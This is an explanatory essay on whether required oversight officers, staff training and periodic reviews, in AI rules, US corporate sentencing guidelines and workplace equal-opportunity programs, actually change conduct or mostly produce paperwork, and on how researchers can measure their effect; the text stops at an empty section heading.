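# Do required AI oversight officers and annual reviews change conduct or only produce paperwork?

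## What the rules require and how their effect can be measured

Governments can regulate an organization by setting the result they want, such as a limit on what a factory may discharge into a river, or by telling it how to manage itself and counting on good management to prevent harm. Three common management duties are to name a person responsible for compliance or risk, to train staff, and to review the organization's systems at set intervals, usually every year. Regulators imposed such duties on banks, factories and employers long before anyone imposed them on users of artificial intelligence. In *Building Better Compliance*, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese calls such rules "metacompliance requirements", meaning rules about how a firm follows other rules. Whether they reduce misconduct and harm or mostly generate documents is an empirical question that is harder to answer than it looks.

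All three duties now appear in rules on AI. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires the head of every US federal agency to appoint a Chief AI Officer. This is an oversight officer, meaning someone whom a law or policy makes responsible for monitoring compliance or risk. For training, the amended Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act, which took effect in July 2026, requires organizations that provide or use AI systems to support the "AI literacy" of their staff, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). New York City requires a periodic review by barring employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to the city Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment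 Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

### How the duties could change conduct, and how they could fail

In a large organization, no one may be responsible for a risk that concerns many people. An oversight officer is meant to fix that. The officer receives complaints, reads the regulator's letters, and can warn the chief executive in writing, which makes it hard for the executive to claim ignorance later. Training can help prevent violations by people who don't know the rule or don't recognize that it applies to their situation. It can't do much about people who knowingly break the rule because their bonus depends on it. A periodic review requires someone to look for problems. It can uncover unintentional faults, and it makes deliberate violations more likely to be discovered, which should deter some people if they expect discovery to have consequences.

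These mechanisms fail in fairly predictable ways. An officer who can't delay a product or open the relevant files has only a title. The Office of Management and Budget's memo therefore requires Chief AI Officers to have "the necessary authority" and a rank high enough to deal regularly with agency leaders. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, tells outside auditors to assess a large AI developer's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". But formal authority doesn't guarantee power in practice, and an officer who has it may also have conflicting duties. The federal memo asks the same person to promote the use of AI and to police it.

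Annual reviews tend to become less thorough over time. The first takes real work, but the fifth may be last year's text with a new date, because the reviewer has learned that nobody compares them. A third-party audit, done by an outside body, helps with some of this, but the organization often chooses and pays the auditor, who would like to be hired again the next year. An audit's value also depends on the standard it applies. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that Illinois auditors will check whether AI companies kept to their own published commitments. A company could therefore pass by meeting weak commitments.

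A less obvious failure is that other people become less careful. An engineer who used to worry about a hazard may stop once an officer is responsible for it, and a board that has received a clean report may stop asking questions. The duty could then leave an organization worse off than it would be with no duty. Scholars use the term "cosmetic compliance" for the general condition in which a compliance program (the internal rules, staff, training and checks meant to prevent violations) has all its visible parts but no effect on conduct.

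Organizations also have reasons not to find out whether their own compliance program is cosmetic. Garrett and Mitchell (2020), in *Testing Compliance*, call this problem a "compliance trap". A document that records misconduct can reach a prosecutor or a plaintiff's lawyer, so even a firm that hopes its program works may rationally avoid checking. Compliance staff who check may discover that their own work achieved nothing. Regulators are not much more eager to test a program they imposed, since its failure would embarrass them as well.

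Siemens, the German engineering company, pleaded guilty in 2008 to violating the US law against bribing foreign officials and accepted four years of supervision by two outside monitors. When reporters asked for the monitors' reports in 2014, Siemens and the Department of Justice both objected that publication would give competitors a "free roadmap" to an effective compliance program. A federal judge largely agreed. As a result, outsiders couldn't tell whether the program worked, and other companies couldn't learn from it if it did.

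### Activity measures and outcome measures

Coglianese describes effective regulation as three steps: the government makes and enforces rules, the organizations it targets change their behavior, and conditions in the world improve. Management duties add an early step, because the organization has to appoint its officer and set up its courses and reviews before these can change what employees do. Activity measures track that added step by counting policies written, staff trained or reports filed. Outcome measures count the conduct or the harm itself, such as injuries, emissions or data breaches.

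Activity is much easier to count than effects, so organizations count activity. Soltes (2018), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corporate Compliance Programs*, cites a survey of compliance officers in which most firms judged their training by completion rates, so a course counts as "effective" if, say, 90% or 95% of employees finish it. Soltes compares this to rating teachers by the share of students who hand in their final exams, whatever they wrote. In another survey he cites, only 70% of firms tried to measure the impact of their compliance programs, and only half of those, about a third of all firms, were reasonably confident they were doing it properly. Garrett and Mitchell found that nearly all Fortune 100 companies publicly describe extensive compliance programs, but few disclose any systematic attempt to assess the effects.

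For some duties, compliance itself is measured by activity. Under the amended Article 4, organizations need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy" in any individual. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, advises them in *AI literacy* to record what training they gave, how long it took and who attended, so that they can prove compliance at any time. It also advises them to evaluate whether the training met its goals. Writing the law this way is defensible, since no single level of knowledge would suit both a nurse and a programmer. But an organization can fully comply with the article without anyone learning whether its staff use AI any better.

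Counts of what the regulator does are little better as a measure. Coglianese calls reliance on them "bean counting" and points out that a year without enforcement actions could mean either that every firm complied or that violations were rampant and nobody acted on them.

### Why reported violations mislead

Counting violations directly sounds like the solution. The trouble is that nobody sees all of them, and what an organization or regulator has on file is

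*reported violations = actual violations × share detected.*

Recorded violations can rise while conduct improves, because better oversight detects a larger share of them. Suppose a company has 100 violations a year and detects 20% of them, so it records 20. It then appoints a capable officer, opens a hotline and starts reviewing its files properly. Violations fall to 75, but the company now detects 40% of them, so it records 30. Actual violations have fallen by 25%, while recorded violations have risen by 50%. Because the detection rate doubled, the recorded number would fall only if actual violations fell by more than half.

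Reported violations can also fall while actual violations rise. Suppose a second company also starts with 100 violations and 20 reports, but its managers make life unpleasant for people who complain. Violations rise to 120, detection drops to 10%, and only 12 violations are reported. Ranking the two companies by reported violations would make the second look better, even though its conduct is worse. Garrett and Mitchell note that a sound program may even expose a company to more litigation, because it uncovers weaknesses that regulators and plaintiffs can use.

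Criminologists call undetected offenses the "dark figure". *How Can We Tell Whether Compliance Programs Work?*, by van Rooij and Rorie on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, lists several reasons offenses go undetected. Companies are unlikely to report their most serious offenses to regulators. Victims may not know they are victims, as when a cartel secretly fixes prices. Inspectors may not see a workplace as it usually is, because staff have tidied up for the visit.

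Some outcome measures mostly avoid this problem. Deaths are hard to hide, and an instrument on a chimney records emissions whether or not anyone complains. Inspecting a random sample also works, because the inspectors then look equally hard at everybody. Coglianese recounts how the US Environmental Protection Agency once picked one important rule each on air pollution, water pollution and hazardous waste, and inspected several hundred randomly chosen facilities for compliance. About 35% broke the hazardous waste rule and slightly more than 60% broke the water rule. If a regulator ran such a survey before and after imposing a new duty, better hotlines couldn't distort the trend.

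### Selection

Even with a perfect count of violations, comparing organizations that have a compliance program with those that don't can give a badly wrong answer because of selection. Careful firms tend to adopt these programs and would have behaved well anyway.

A hypothetical example shows how large the problem can be. Suppose 50 careful firms each commit 2 violations a year and 50 careless firms each commit 10. Forty of the careful firms and ten of the careless ones appoint an oversight officer, and the officers have no effect. Firms with officers still average 3.6 violations, compared with 8.4 for firms without them. A researcher who compared only these averages would wrongly conclude that appointing an officer cuts violations by more than half.

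Selection can also make a useful program look harmful. Soltes counts 530 organizations that US courts ordered at sentencing between 2002 and 2016 to create compliance programs or take similar steps. Because these organizations are convicted offenders, comparing them with ordinary firms would show more misconduct where programs are more common.

Comparing the same organization before and after the duty began removes fixed differences between firms, but it mixes the duty's effect with that of anything else that changed over time. For example, US air became much cleaner over fifty years of federal regulation. Coglianese gives the rules some of the credit, but points out that many polluting industries moved overseas for cheaper labor in the same period, so some of the improvement would have happened anyway. The comparison can also mislead when a company adopts a program after a scandal, because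 an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more normal one with or without a new compliance officer.

### Research designs that deal with selection

To measure the duty's effect, a researcher needs to know how the same organizations would have behaved without it. Nobody can observe that, so researchers use the designs below to look for a believable comparison.

In a **randomized trial**, chance decides who gets the measure. A bank might draw lots to choose which half of its branches take a new training course and then compare misconduct in the two halves. With enough branches, careful and careless ones are split about evenly between the halves, so selection no longer explains a difference in misconduct. In *Will They Finally Test Compliance?*, Garrett lists experiments, random sampling, audits and performance tests as ways to test compliance, and wants regulators to collect the results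 and spread the practices that work. Trials suit training better than laws because legislatures rarely assign legal duties at random.

A **natural experiment** uses a division that somebody made for reasons other than research. For example, a rule may apply in one state but not in the next, or to one industry this year and a similar one three years later. The researcher has to argue that the division was more or less unrelated to conduct, and that argument deserves close scrutiny because the study's conclusion depends on it. The last two designs are common ways of analyzing such a division.

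**Difference-in-differences** compares the change in a group under a new rule with the change in a similar group outside it. Suppose injuries per thousand workers fall from 50 to 40 in factories under the rule, and from 60 to 54 in similar factories outside it. Judging by the second group, 6 of the first group's 10-point drop probably would have happened anyway, so the estimated effect is 4 fewer injuries per thousand workers. The groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes they would have moved in parallel without the rule. Researchers usually check whether the groups moved together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but some other event could still have affected only one group in the year the rule began.

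**Regression discontinuity** works where a rule starts at a threshold. If a duty covers firms with 50 or more employees, firms with 49 and firms with 51 should be much alike except for the duty, so a sudden change in conduct at the threshold is probably the duty's effect. The design fails if firms deliberately stay at 49 to escape the rule, since those may be the firms with something to hide. It also estimates the effect only near the threshold and needs many organizations there. The Illinois audit duty for AI developers starts at $500 million in annual revenue, but too few companies train models of the size the law covers for a comparison around that figure to work.

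None of these designs can correct for a bad outcome measure. If the company with 75 violations and 30 reports had been part of an otherwise flawless randomized trial that counted reports, the results would have wrongly indicated that the program increased misconduct by half.

### What "no detectable effect" means

Studies of compliance duties often find that a rule had no detectable effect, or no statistically significant one. This means that chance could explain the difference the researchers measured, not that they showed the effect to be zero. The range of effects that fit the data is more informative. If that range runs from 25% fewer violations to 15% more, we learn very little from the study, and the program could easily be worthwhile. A range from 1% fewer to 1% more is evidence that the duty has almost no effect on the outcome measured.

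One should expect small effects here. Coglianese reads the research as showing that compliance management systems, at least as firms have run them in the past, have "at most only a small positive impact on compliance". A study needs many organizations to detect an effect that small. Even a large effect is hard to detect when the outcome is a rare disaster. Suppose that 1 firm in 100 has a serious accident each year and that a new duty halves the risk. If a study compares 200 firms under the duty with 200 outside it for a year, the expected number of accidents is one in the first group and two in the second. About four times in ten, the firms under the duty will have at least as many accidents as the others.

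A study can also find no effect because it makes a poor comparison. Coglianese cites work by Dorothy Lund and Natasha Sarin on nearly 275 companies that US authorities prosecuted between 2001 and 2018. Whether a company was prosecuted again did not correlate with whether it had to accept audits or an outside monitor. The monitors may have achieved nothing, or a real improvement may have been canceled out, either because prosecutors presumably send monitors to the companies they trust least or because a monitor makes a second offense easier to spot.

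If half the organizations under a rule ignored it, or if most of the comparison group had appointed officers voluntarily, a null result means that passing the law changed little. It doesn't show what a capable officer or an honest review does in an organization that wouldn't otherwise have had one.

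## Corporate compliance programs under the US sentencing guidelines

Under US federal law, a company is generally liable for crimes its employees commit while acting for it. A company can't go to prison, so its punishment is mostly a fine, and in the 1980s Congress worried that many firms treated these fines as a cost of doing business. In 1991 the US Sentencing Commission, which writes federal sentencing rules, adopted guidelines for organizations that reduce the fine if a convicted organization already had an effective compliance program. No company has to have one, but the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec argues in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that the difference in penalties makes programs compulsory "for all practical purposes".

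The model for these compliance programs came largely from defense contractors. In the mid-1980s a whistleblower exposed overbilling and kickbacks in the industry, and 55 contractors fended off tighter federal regulation by agreeing to adopt ethics codes, train their staff and open hotlines. Their representatives later testified before the Sentencing Commission. The Commission's early drafts gave no discount on fines for compliance programs. One draft would have based fines on the harm done and the probability of detection, but the Commission had no reliable data on how often corporate crimes are detected. Business groups lobbied hard for the discount and got it in the 1991 guidelines, which some people in the compliance industry joked would guarantee work for ethics consultants.

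### What a program must contain

The current manual, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), defines an effective program as one that an organization designs, implements and enforces so that it is "generally effective in preventing and detecting criminal conduct". At a minimum, the organization must:

- set standards and procedures to prevent and detect crime;
- make a senior manager responsible for the program, give whoever runs it day to day enough resources, authority and direct access to the board, and have the board oversee it;
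- try to keep people with a record of misconduct out of positions of authority;
- train everyone from directors to ordinary employees;
- monitor and audit for crime, periodically evaluate the program, and run a channel through which staff can report concerns without fear of retaliation;
- reward compliance and discipline violations consistently;
- respond to any crime it finds and fix the program if necessary.

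The company must also periodically assess its risk of crime and adjust the program to match. A small firm can do all this informally, for example by training people at staff meetings and having the owner walk around and watch.

Several of these requirements date from 2004. Congress had ordered a review of the guidelines after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, and the Commission responded by moving the criteria from its commentary into a separate guideline. It spelled out the board's duties and made training mandatory, including for senior people. Before that, organizations could send out written material instead. The Commission also required organizations to promote a culture that encourages ethical conduct, which is much harder to verify than a training course. In 2010 it gave firms a reason to let compliance staff report directly to the board, by allowing some that did so to keep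 the credit even when a senior manager had been involved in the crime.

### What the credit is worth

A judge starts with a base fine, which is the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table of offense levels, the organization's gain from the crime, or the loss it caused deliberately or recklessly. The judge then works out a culpability score. Every organization starts at 5 points. An effective program takes off 3, and other factors add or remove points. Each score has a minimum and a maximum multiplier, so

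*fine range = base fine × minimum multiplier to base fine × maximum multiplier.*

For a base fine of $10 million, the manual's multipliers give these ranges:

| Situation | Score | Multipliers | Fine range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustments | 5 | 1.00–2.00 | $10–20 million |
| Effective program | 2 | 0.40–0.80 | $4–8 million |
| Cooperates and accepts responsibility, no program | 3 | 0.60–1.20 | $6–12 million |
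| Cooperates and accepts responsibility, effective program | 0 | 0.05–0.20 | $0.5–2 million |
| Promptly reports itself, cooperates and accepts responsibility, no program | 0 | 0.05–0.20 | $0.5–2 million |
| Senior manager involved, 5,000 or more employees, no program | 10 | 2.00–4.00 | $20–40 million |

A compliance program alone cuts the fine range by 60%. For a company that cooperates, having a program cuts the top of the range by 83% and the bottom by 92%. But a company that promptly reports its own crime, cooperates and accepts responsibility gets the lowest range even without a program. A program's value to such a company is that it might find the crime in time for the company to report it.

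A company can easily lose the sentencing credit for its compliance program. It does so if it learns of an offense and unreasonably delays reporting it to the authorities. It usually also loses the credit if a senior manager took part in the crime, condoned it or deliberately ignored it. Organizations with fewer than 200 employees can still try to persuade the judge that their program was effective, though this is probably hard when the owner committed the fraud.

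The U.S. Sentencing Commission still adjusts the guidelines. Its *Inflationary Adjustment* (2026) raises the dollar amounts in the base fine table and other tables. Its *Sentencing Guidelines for United States Courts* (2026) gives November 1, 2026 as the effective date for that year's amendments.

### Thirty years of sentences

*The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022), written by three members of the Commission's staff, reviews the Commission's data for fiscal years 1992 to 2021. Federal courts sentenced 4,946 organizations in that time, and 11 of them received the credit for an effective compliance program.

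Most of these organizations never had a real chance at the credit, which makes that number less damning than it looks. The fine rules don't cover environmental crimes, which made up 24% of the cases, and judges can skip the rules when an organization clearly can't pay. Courts applied them to only 2,421 organizations, so the 11 are about 0.5% of those eligible. Most organizations also had no program to credit: 89.6% had none, and 398 had a program of some kind. (The 398 are the remaining 10.4%, which implies that the Commission had this information for about 3,800 organizations.) At most about 3% of the known programs earned the credit.

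We can learn very little from the 11 successful programs. Six belonged to organizations with fewer than 50 employees. In seven cases the court also raised the culpability score because people in authority had been involved in the crime or had tolerated it. None of the 11 organizations had reported itself. Grilli and colleagues couldn't establish how these programs met the criteria, because probation officers' reports to the judge don't describe them in enough detail. So the government has offered a discount for effective programs for three decades without producing a public description of them.

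Based on the 89.6% figure, the Commission suggests that the lack of an effective program "may be a contributing factor" in criminal prosecutions. The data can't support this, because they cover only convicted organizations. Testing the claim requires knowing how common programs are among similar firms that weren't convicted. Of the sentenced organizations, 70.4% had fewer than 50 employees, and small firms rarely have formal compliance programs. If nine in ten comparable firms have no program, about nine in ten convicted firms will have none even if programs are useless.

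Prosecutors' decisions distort the figure further. Suppose 100 companies with a compliance program and 100 without one commit the same crime. Prosecutors convict all 100 without a program but only 50 of those with one, settling out of court with the other 50 because their programs look good. Two thirds of the convicted companies then have no program, even though having one made no difference to who broke the law.

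The same problems prevent the opposite conclusion, that programs are failing more often. The share of sentenced organizations with a program rose from below 20% in every year before 2018 to 58% in fiscal year 2021. But courts sentenced only 90 organizations that year, and the rise may just mean that more firms now have programs or that the mix of defendants changed.

The median fine over the 30 years was $100,000. A 60% discount on that fine would save a company $60,000 once, and only if it were caught and convicted. That probably wouldn't pay a compliance officer for a year, so the discount can't have given a typical small defendant much reason to build a program.

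### Credit before conviction

Large companies have a better reason to adopt compliance programs, because a program can help them avoid conviction altogether. In 1999 Eric Holder, then deputy attorney general, announced that prosecutors would weigh a company's compliance program when deciding whether to charge it. A company with a good program is still liable for the crime, but the Justice Department may agree to defer prosecution in exchange for changes at the company. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted similar policies and go easier on companies that police themselves. The health department modeled its compliance guidance for hospitals and other providers on the sentencing criteria.

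Since 2017 the Justice Department has published guidance on how to judge a compliance program. Prosecutors ask whether the program is well designed, whether the company applies it earnestly and in good faith, and whether it works in practice. The guidance covers each question in far more detail. The department has revised it several times, and a 2024 revision added questions about how companies manage the risks of new technology, including AI. As of 2022 the department employed former compliance officers to help assess programs, and it wanted chief compliance officers to have "true independence, authority, and stature".

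Prosecutors are right to ask whether a compliance program works in practice, but they are badly placed to answer. They encounter a company because something went wrong there, and they don't know how many crimes its program prevented. Much of the evidence they can examine is the company's own account of its policies, training and investigations.

The guidelines have clearly increased companies' compliance activity. In a 2000 survey of ethics officers that Krawiec cites, 53% said the guidelines had "a lot of influence" on their organization's commitment to ethics. The guidelines also helped create the job of ethics and compliance officer. Corporate law added to the pressure. *In Search of Effective Ethics and Compliance Programs* (2014) describes public companies devoting extensive resources to compliance after Congress tightened accounting law in 2002, and notes that directors of Delaware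 corporations have a duty to try to ensure that an adequate reporting system exists.

### Why firms might buy only the appearance

Krawiec argues that the incentive rewards the wrong thing. The law reduces penalties for programs that work, but courts and regulators can't easily observe whether a program works, particularly after a crime, when it has failed at least once. Under the guidelines, one failure doesn't prove that a program is ineffective, so a judge would have to know how often it had succeeded. A judge can see only a code of conduct, a training record and a person with the right title, all of which are easy to copy. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore adopt them, receive the reduced penalty and keep breaking the law.

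Reducing penalties for companies with cosmetic compliance programs could weaken deterrence. Suppose a crime would earn a company $3 million but carry a one in five chance of a conviction costing $20 million. The expected penalty is $4 million, so the company would lose money on average. Now suppose a cosmetic program costs $500,000 and would cut the penalty by 60%, to $8 million. The expected penalty falls to $1.6 million, which leaves the company with an expected profit of $900,000 after paying for the program.

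This can happen even if the company as a whole doesn't gain. A manager whose bonus depends on sales may benefit from the misconduct while shareholders pay the fine, and that manager would want a compliance program that looks good but finds nothing.

Krawiec argues that compliance programs also burden honest firms. A company whose managers care about the law might keep its staff in line through good leadership and sensible pay. It still has to buy the standard codes and courses, because some employee will eventually break the law and the company will need to show that it had them. These requirements keep growing because legislators leave terms like "effective" vague, and mostly companies, their lawyers and compliance consultants fill in the details. Companies want protection from liability, and consultants want to sell more compliance services. The sociologist Lauren Edelman gives a related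 account of how employers responded to discrimination law.

Krawiec accepts that most managers probably want to obey the law and may use their compliance programs to do so. But she argues that a legal system that can't distinguish these programs from cosmetic ones shouldn't give companies large penalty reductions for having a program.

Only 11 organizations got the credit in 30 years, so judges don't seem to have been fooled. Krawiec offered another explanation in 2003, when the count for 1994 to 2001 was two. She argued that the organizations that reach sentencing are mostly small ones without programs, while large companies negotiate settlements or plea agreements in which their programs matter a lot. If she is right, any mimicry helps companies in those negotiations, and the sentencing data can't be used to measure how often it happens.

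Another objection is that a cosmetic program carries some risk for the company. Employees may take the hotline seriously and call it, which leaves a record that someone warned the company. Garrett and Mitchell say this kind of document makes firms wary of testing their programs. A firm that wants to keep breaking the law might be better off with no hotline. This makes a cosmetic program less attractive than the simple argument suggests, though a determined firm can still set up a hotline that nobody trusts.

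Krawiec lists the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen among the defenders of the fine reductions, based on a 1997 article. Arlen had come to a much less favorable view by the time she published *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2012).

### Studies that measured violations

In 2003 Krawiec could find only three large studies that tested the kind of program the guidelines recommend. None found that such programs deterred violations.

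The earliest study, by M. Cash Mathews, compared the ethics codes of 485 corporations with the actions that four federal agencies took against them between 1973 and 1980. Mathews found little relationship between the two. Some kinds of code, including those that stressed the company's reputation, were associated with more violations. Mathews suggested, as one possible explanation, that law-abiding companies feel less need to promote their reputation. The study predates the guidelines, so it tests codes and their enforcement rather than the full compliance programs that companies adopted after 1991.

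*Motive, Opportunity, Choice, and Corporate Illegality* (McKendall and Wagner, 1997) studied environmental violations at 80 US industrial companies. Serious violations were more frequent in less profitable industries. A company's ethical climate was related to serious violations only in combination with other features, such as its size and how decentralized it was. With 80 companies and that many interacting factors, the study could easily miss a modest benefit or show a pattern that is due to chance.

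Marie McKendall, Beverly DeMarr and Catherine Jones-Rikkers published the most direct test in 2002. They followed companies over time and compared how much of the recommended program each one had with its violations of federal workplace safety rules. Krawiec reports that the programs didn't reduce violations, and that the one robust finding was that companies with more of the recommended elements had more willful and repeat violations. Managers are most likely to know about these kinds of violations, so the researchers suggested that some companies use their programs to hide management's involvement or to limit the company's liability.

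That fits the theory of cosmetic compliance well, but there are more innocent explanations. A company can commit a repeat violation only if an inspector has already cited it for a similar one, and companies with a bad record have more reason to adopt a program. In that case, the earlier violations would have led to the program. A program could also make it easier to prove that a violation was willful. If an internal audit records a missing machine guard and nobody replaces it, the inspector has written evidence that the company knew. Without the audit, the inspector might record an ordinary violation.

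A general ethics program also wouldn't necessarily reduce safety violations, because many of these programs concentrate on fraud, bribery and price-fixing rather than workplace hazards. The study is therefore better evidence against the claim that a program makes a company obey the law in all areas than against the claim that it can reduce the particular crimes it targets.

McKendall and her colleagues measured every recommended element except the appointment of a specific person responsible for the program. We therefore can't tell from their results whether appointing such a person helps, which matters a good deal for rules about oversight officers.

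Ethics codes have attracted more research, most of it weak. Mark Schwartz interviewed 57 employees at four large Canadian companies and found that they couldn't give specific examples of their company's code changing their behavior. Some had never looked at it. This is some evidence against codes, but people may not remember a bribe they never considered paying, so interviews will tend to miss any deterrence. Studies with more favorable conclusions often use a worse method, just asking people whether they think codes matter.

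Outside the United States, the largest body of evidence comes from Australia, where the competition regulator has encouraged companies to set up compliance programs since 1991 and has sometimes forced them to. For *An Empirical Study of the Implementation of Trade Practices Compliance Systems* (2006), Parker and Nielsen surveyed 999 of the country's largest businesses about which parts of a program they had put in place. In a 2009 article based on the survey, they found that companies with more formal systems managed compliance somewhat better in practice, and that managers' values and available resources mattered too. These results are more encouraging than those of the American studies. But they rest on companies' descriptions of their own practices rather than a count of violations, and someone who reports having a good system will probably also report that it works.

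None of these studies had a good comparison group. The guidelines took effect nationwide on a single day, so there were no similar American companies outside them. The manual contains one possible natural experiment. Judges must impose probation on a convicted organization that has 50 or more employees and no effective program, and they can order it to create one. A researcher could compare the later conduct of organizations just above and just below 50 employees, but fewer than 500 of the organizations sentenced in 30 years had between 50 and 99 employees, and judges often impose probation on smaller ones for other reasons. Few would be convicted again with or without a program, since only 2.4% of organizations sentenced under the fine rules had their score raised for earlier misconduct. A study that small would almost certainly detect no effect.

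### Hotlines and the parts that may work

A compliance program combines several measures, so programs can fail on average even if some of their parts are useful. David Hess, a business ethics scholar, defended programs on roughly these grounds in a 2016 review of the evidence. In his view, formal elements can help, but much depends on whether employees see an ethical culture behind them. The practical question is which parts to keep. Researchers can test some parts separately, for example by assigning training at random, and they have also studied hotlines.

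In a 2020 study, Eugene Soltes contacted corporate hotlines with test inquiries about possible misconduct. Most of the hotlines worked. At a substantial minority of companies, something obstructed the report, such as contact details that didn't work, even though these companies could truthfully have told a prosecutor that they had a hotline.

This result partly supports Krawiec, because it confirms that a hotline can be cosmetic. But it also shows that her first premise, that outsiders can't observe effectiveness, is less true of some components than others. Anyone can find out whether a hotline works by calling it. A regulator could call hundreds of companies a year at little cost, and a company that expected the call would have a reason to keep the line working. Outsiders would find it much harder to test whether the company then investigates properly, or whether the person who called still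 has a job a year later.

Also in 2020, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch used records from a large commercial hotline provider to compare the number of internal reports at public companies with the companies' later legal trouble. More reports were associated with fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and with smaller amounts paid. This is probably because companies can use reports to deal with problems before they reach court, and because people report more where they expect someone to listen.

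Fines and lawsuits measure outcomes better than internal reports do, because a good hotline by itself increases reports but not fines or lawsuits. Selection is still a problem, and forcing a badly run company to install the same hotline might do nothing. Still, the study is some of the better evidence that a component of these programs is useful, and it suggests that a board should worry more about a hotline with almost no calls than about a busy one.

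The influences that seem to matter most are the hardest to require by rule. Krawiec cites several studies in which top managers' attitudes, the company's culture and what it pays people for influenced misconduct more than codes or training did. In one survey, nearly all managers ranked support from the top above such formal measures, though managers may overrate their own importance. The 2004 amendment tried to bring culture into the guidelines, but prosecutors mostly see what a company has written about its culture. Gary Weaver and colleagues found in 1999 that outside pressure, including from the guidelines, tended to produce formal changes, such as ethics codes, that had little connection to a company's daily work. Programs that reached into daily work depended more on senior managers' commitment.

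## Equal-opportunity offices and reviews in US workplaces

In 1961 President Kennedy ordered companies with federal contracts to take "affirmative action" to end race discrimination. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 then banned discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin at nearly all private employers. According to *Organizations and Law*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on the sociologist Lauren Edelman, the Act never clearly defined "discrimination", so employers had to work out for themselves what compliance meant. Firms changed little at first (Dobbin and Kalev 2021).

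General Electric set up an equal-opportunity office in 1968, and experts soon advised other companies to copy it. In 1971 the Labor Department ordered larger contractors to write affirmative action plans. Every year they had to compare their workforce with the labor market, set goals for hiring women and minorities, and outline a timetable. They were also supposed to put someone in charge with the authority and resources to carry out the plan. The order thus combined an oversight officer with a periodic review. Dobbin and Kalev report in *Why Firms Need Diversity Managers and Task Forces* that about one in twenty US employers had an affirmative action office in 1970 and one in five by the late 1980s.

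Many employers also created grievance procedures. An employee who felt discriminated against could complain to an internal tribunal, which could overrule the manager, impose discipline and award compensation.

### Symbolic compliance

Edelman argued that equal-opportunity offices and reviews spread because they looked like compliance, whether or not they reduced discrimination. Personnel professionals and lawyers recommended them, sometimes exaggerating the legal risk of going without them. Once most large employers had them, people expected a fair employer to have them.

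Employers' lawyers pointed to the structures in court, and judges, who also lacked a clear definition of compliance, began to accept them as evidence of it. Employers thus helped write the standard by which courts judged them. Edelman (2016), in the book *Working Law*, calls this the "endogeneity" of law, meaning that the law partly comes from the organizations it regulates. This claim distinguishes the theory from a general complaint about window dressing. Krawiec's argument about cosmetic compliance draws on this research.

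In 1998, the Supreme Court gave employers a defense in some cases of harassment by a supervisor. An employer can escape liability if it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the victim unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure. Having a procedure isn't automatically enough, but an employer without one would struggle to use the defense. Edelman and several colleagues studied 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly inferred fair treatment from the mere presence of structures such as complaint procedures.

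That is strong evidence about courts, but it doesn't show whether the structures work. *Rage against the Iron Cage* (Dobbin, Schrage and Kalev, 2015) cites a 1999 study in which Edelman and two coauthors found that grievance procedures didn't reduce civil-rights complaints to the government. But conduct could still have improved if the procedures also made employees more willing to complain.

Kalev and Dobbin (2006), in *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces*, estimate that after an employer adopted a grievance procedure, the odds of a manager being Black fell by about 3% for women and 6% for men. Dobbin and colleagues suggest that managers resent controls on their decisions and resist them. The decline may also arise because employers adopt a procedure when they are already in trouble.

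### Which programs changed who became a manager

*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) is the most detailed test of these structures. Federal law requires private employers with more than 100 employees, and some smaller contractors, to report the race and sex of their workers every year in nine broad job categories. The researchers randomly sampled workplaces that filed these reports and interviewed a manager at each, usually in human resources, about seven programs and when each began and ended. Their final data covered 708 workplaces from 1971 to 2002, with a median of 25 years per workplace.

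The model compares each workplace with itself before and after it adopted a program, and removes changes that affected all workplaces in a given year. It also adjusts for lawsuits, recruitment programs, the local labor force and many other factors. This is much like difference-in-differences, with the trend estimated from workplaces that hadn't adopted the program.

The researchers measured the odds that a manager belongs to a group, which is the group's share of managers divided by everyone else's share. For example, white women held 15.7% of management jobs in the average workplace when it appointed full-time diversity staff, so their odds were 0.157 ÷ 0.843, or 0.186. The researchers estimate that the appointment raised these odds by 11%, to 0.207, which is a 17.1% share of management jobs.

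The table gives the estimated change in odds while each program was in place. "None" means no statistically significant effect.

| Program | Workplaces with it in 2002 | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | 63% | +9% | none | +4% |
| Diversity committee | 19% | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | 11% | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training for managers | 39% | none | −7% | none |
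| Rating managers on diversity | 19% | +6% | none | −8% |
| Networking programs | 19% | +8% | none | −9% |
| Mentoring programs | 11% | none | +24% | none |

Kalev and colleagues call the first three programs "responsibility structures" because each makes a person or group responsible for progress. These were the only programs that helped more than one group, and none hurt any group. Training was the most common program after affirmative action plans, but on average it helped no group.

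The gains look smaller when expressed as shares of management jobs. Committees raised Black women's share from 1.4% to 1.8%, and diversity staff raised Black men's from 2.1% to 2.4%. These programs explain only a small part of the fall in white men's share from 81% to 61% between 1971 and 2002.

The affirmative action plan, the program federal rules required of larger contractors, had the smallest effects of the three. Some contractors evidently didn't take the duty seriously, since 7% never wrote a plan.

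Diversity staff also seem to have done less to increase the share of Black managers at federal contractors. They raised Black women's odds of being managers by about 23% at employers without federal contracts but only 8% at contractors, and Black men's by 27% and 10%. The effect for white women was larger at contractors, but chance could explain the difference. Contractors often had an affirmative action officer already, so a diversity manager may have added less. Or employers who appointed diversity staff without federal pressure may have cared more about the result. If so, the contractor figures are a better guide to what a legal duty would achieve.

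### What the responsible people did

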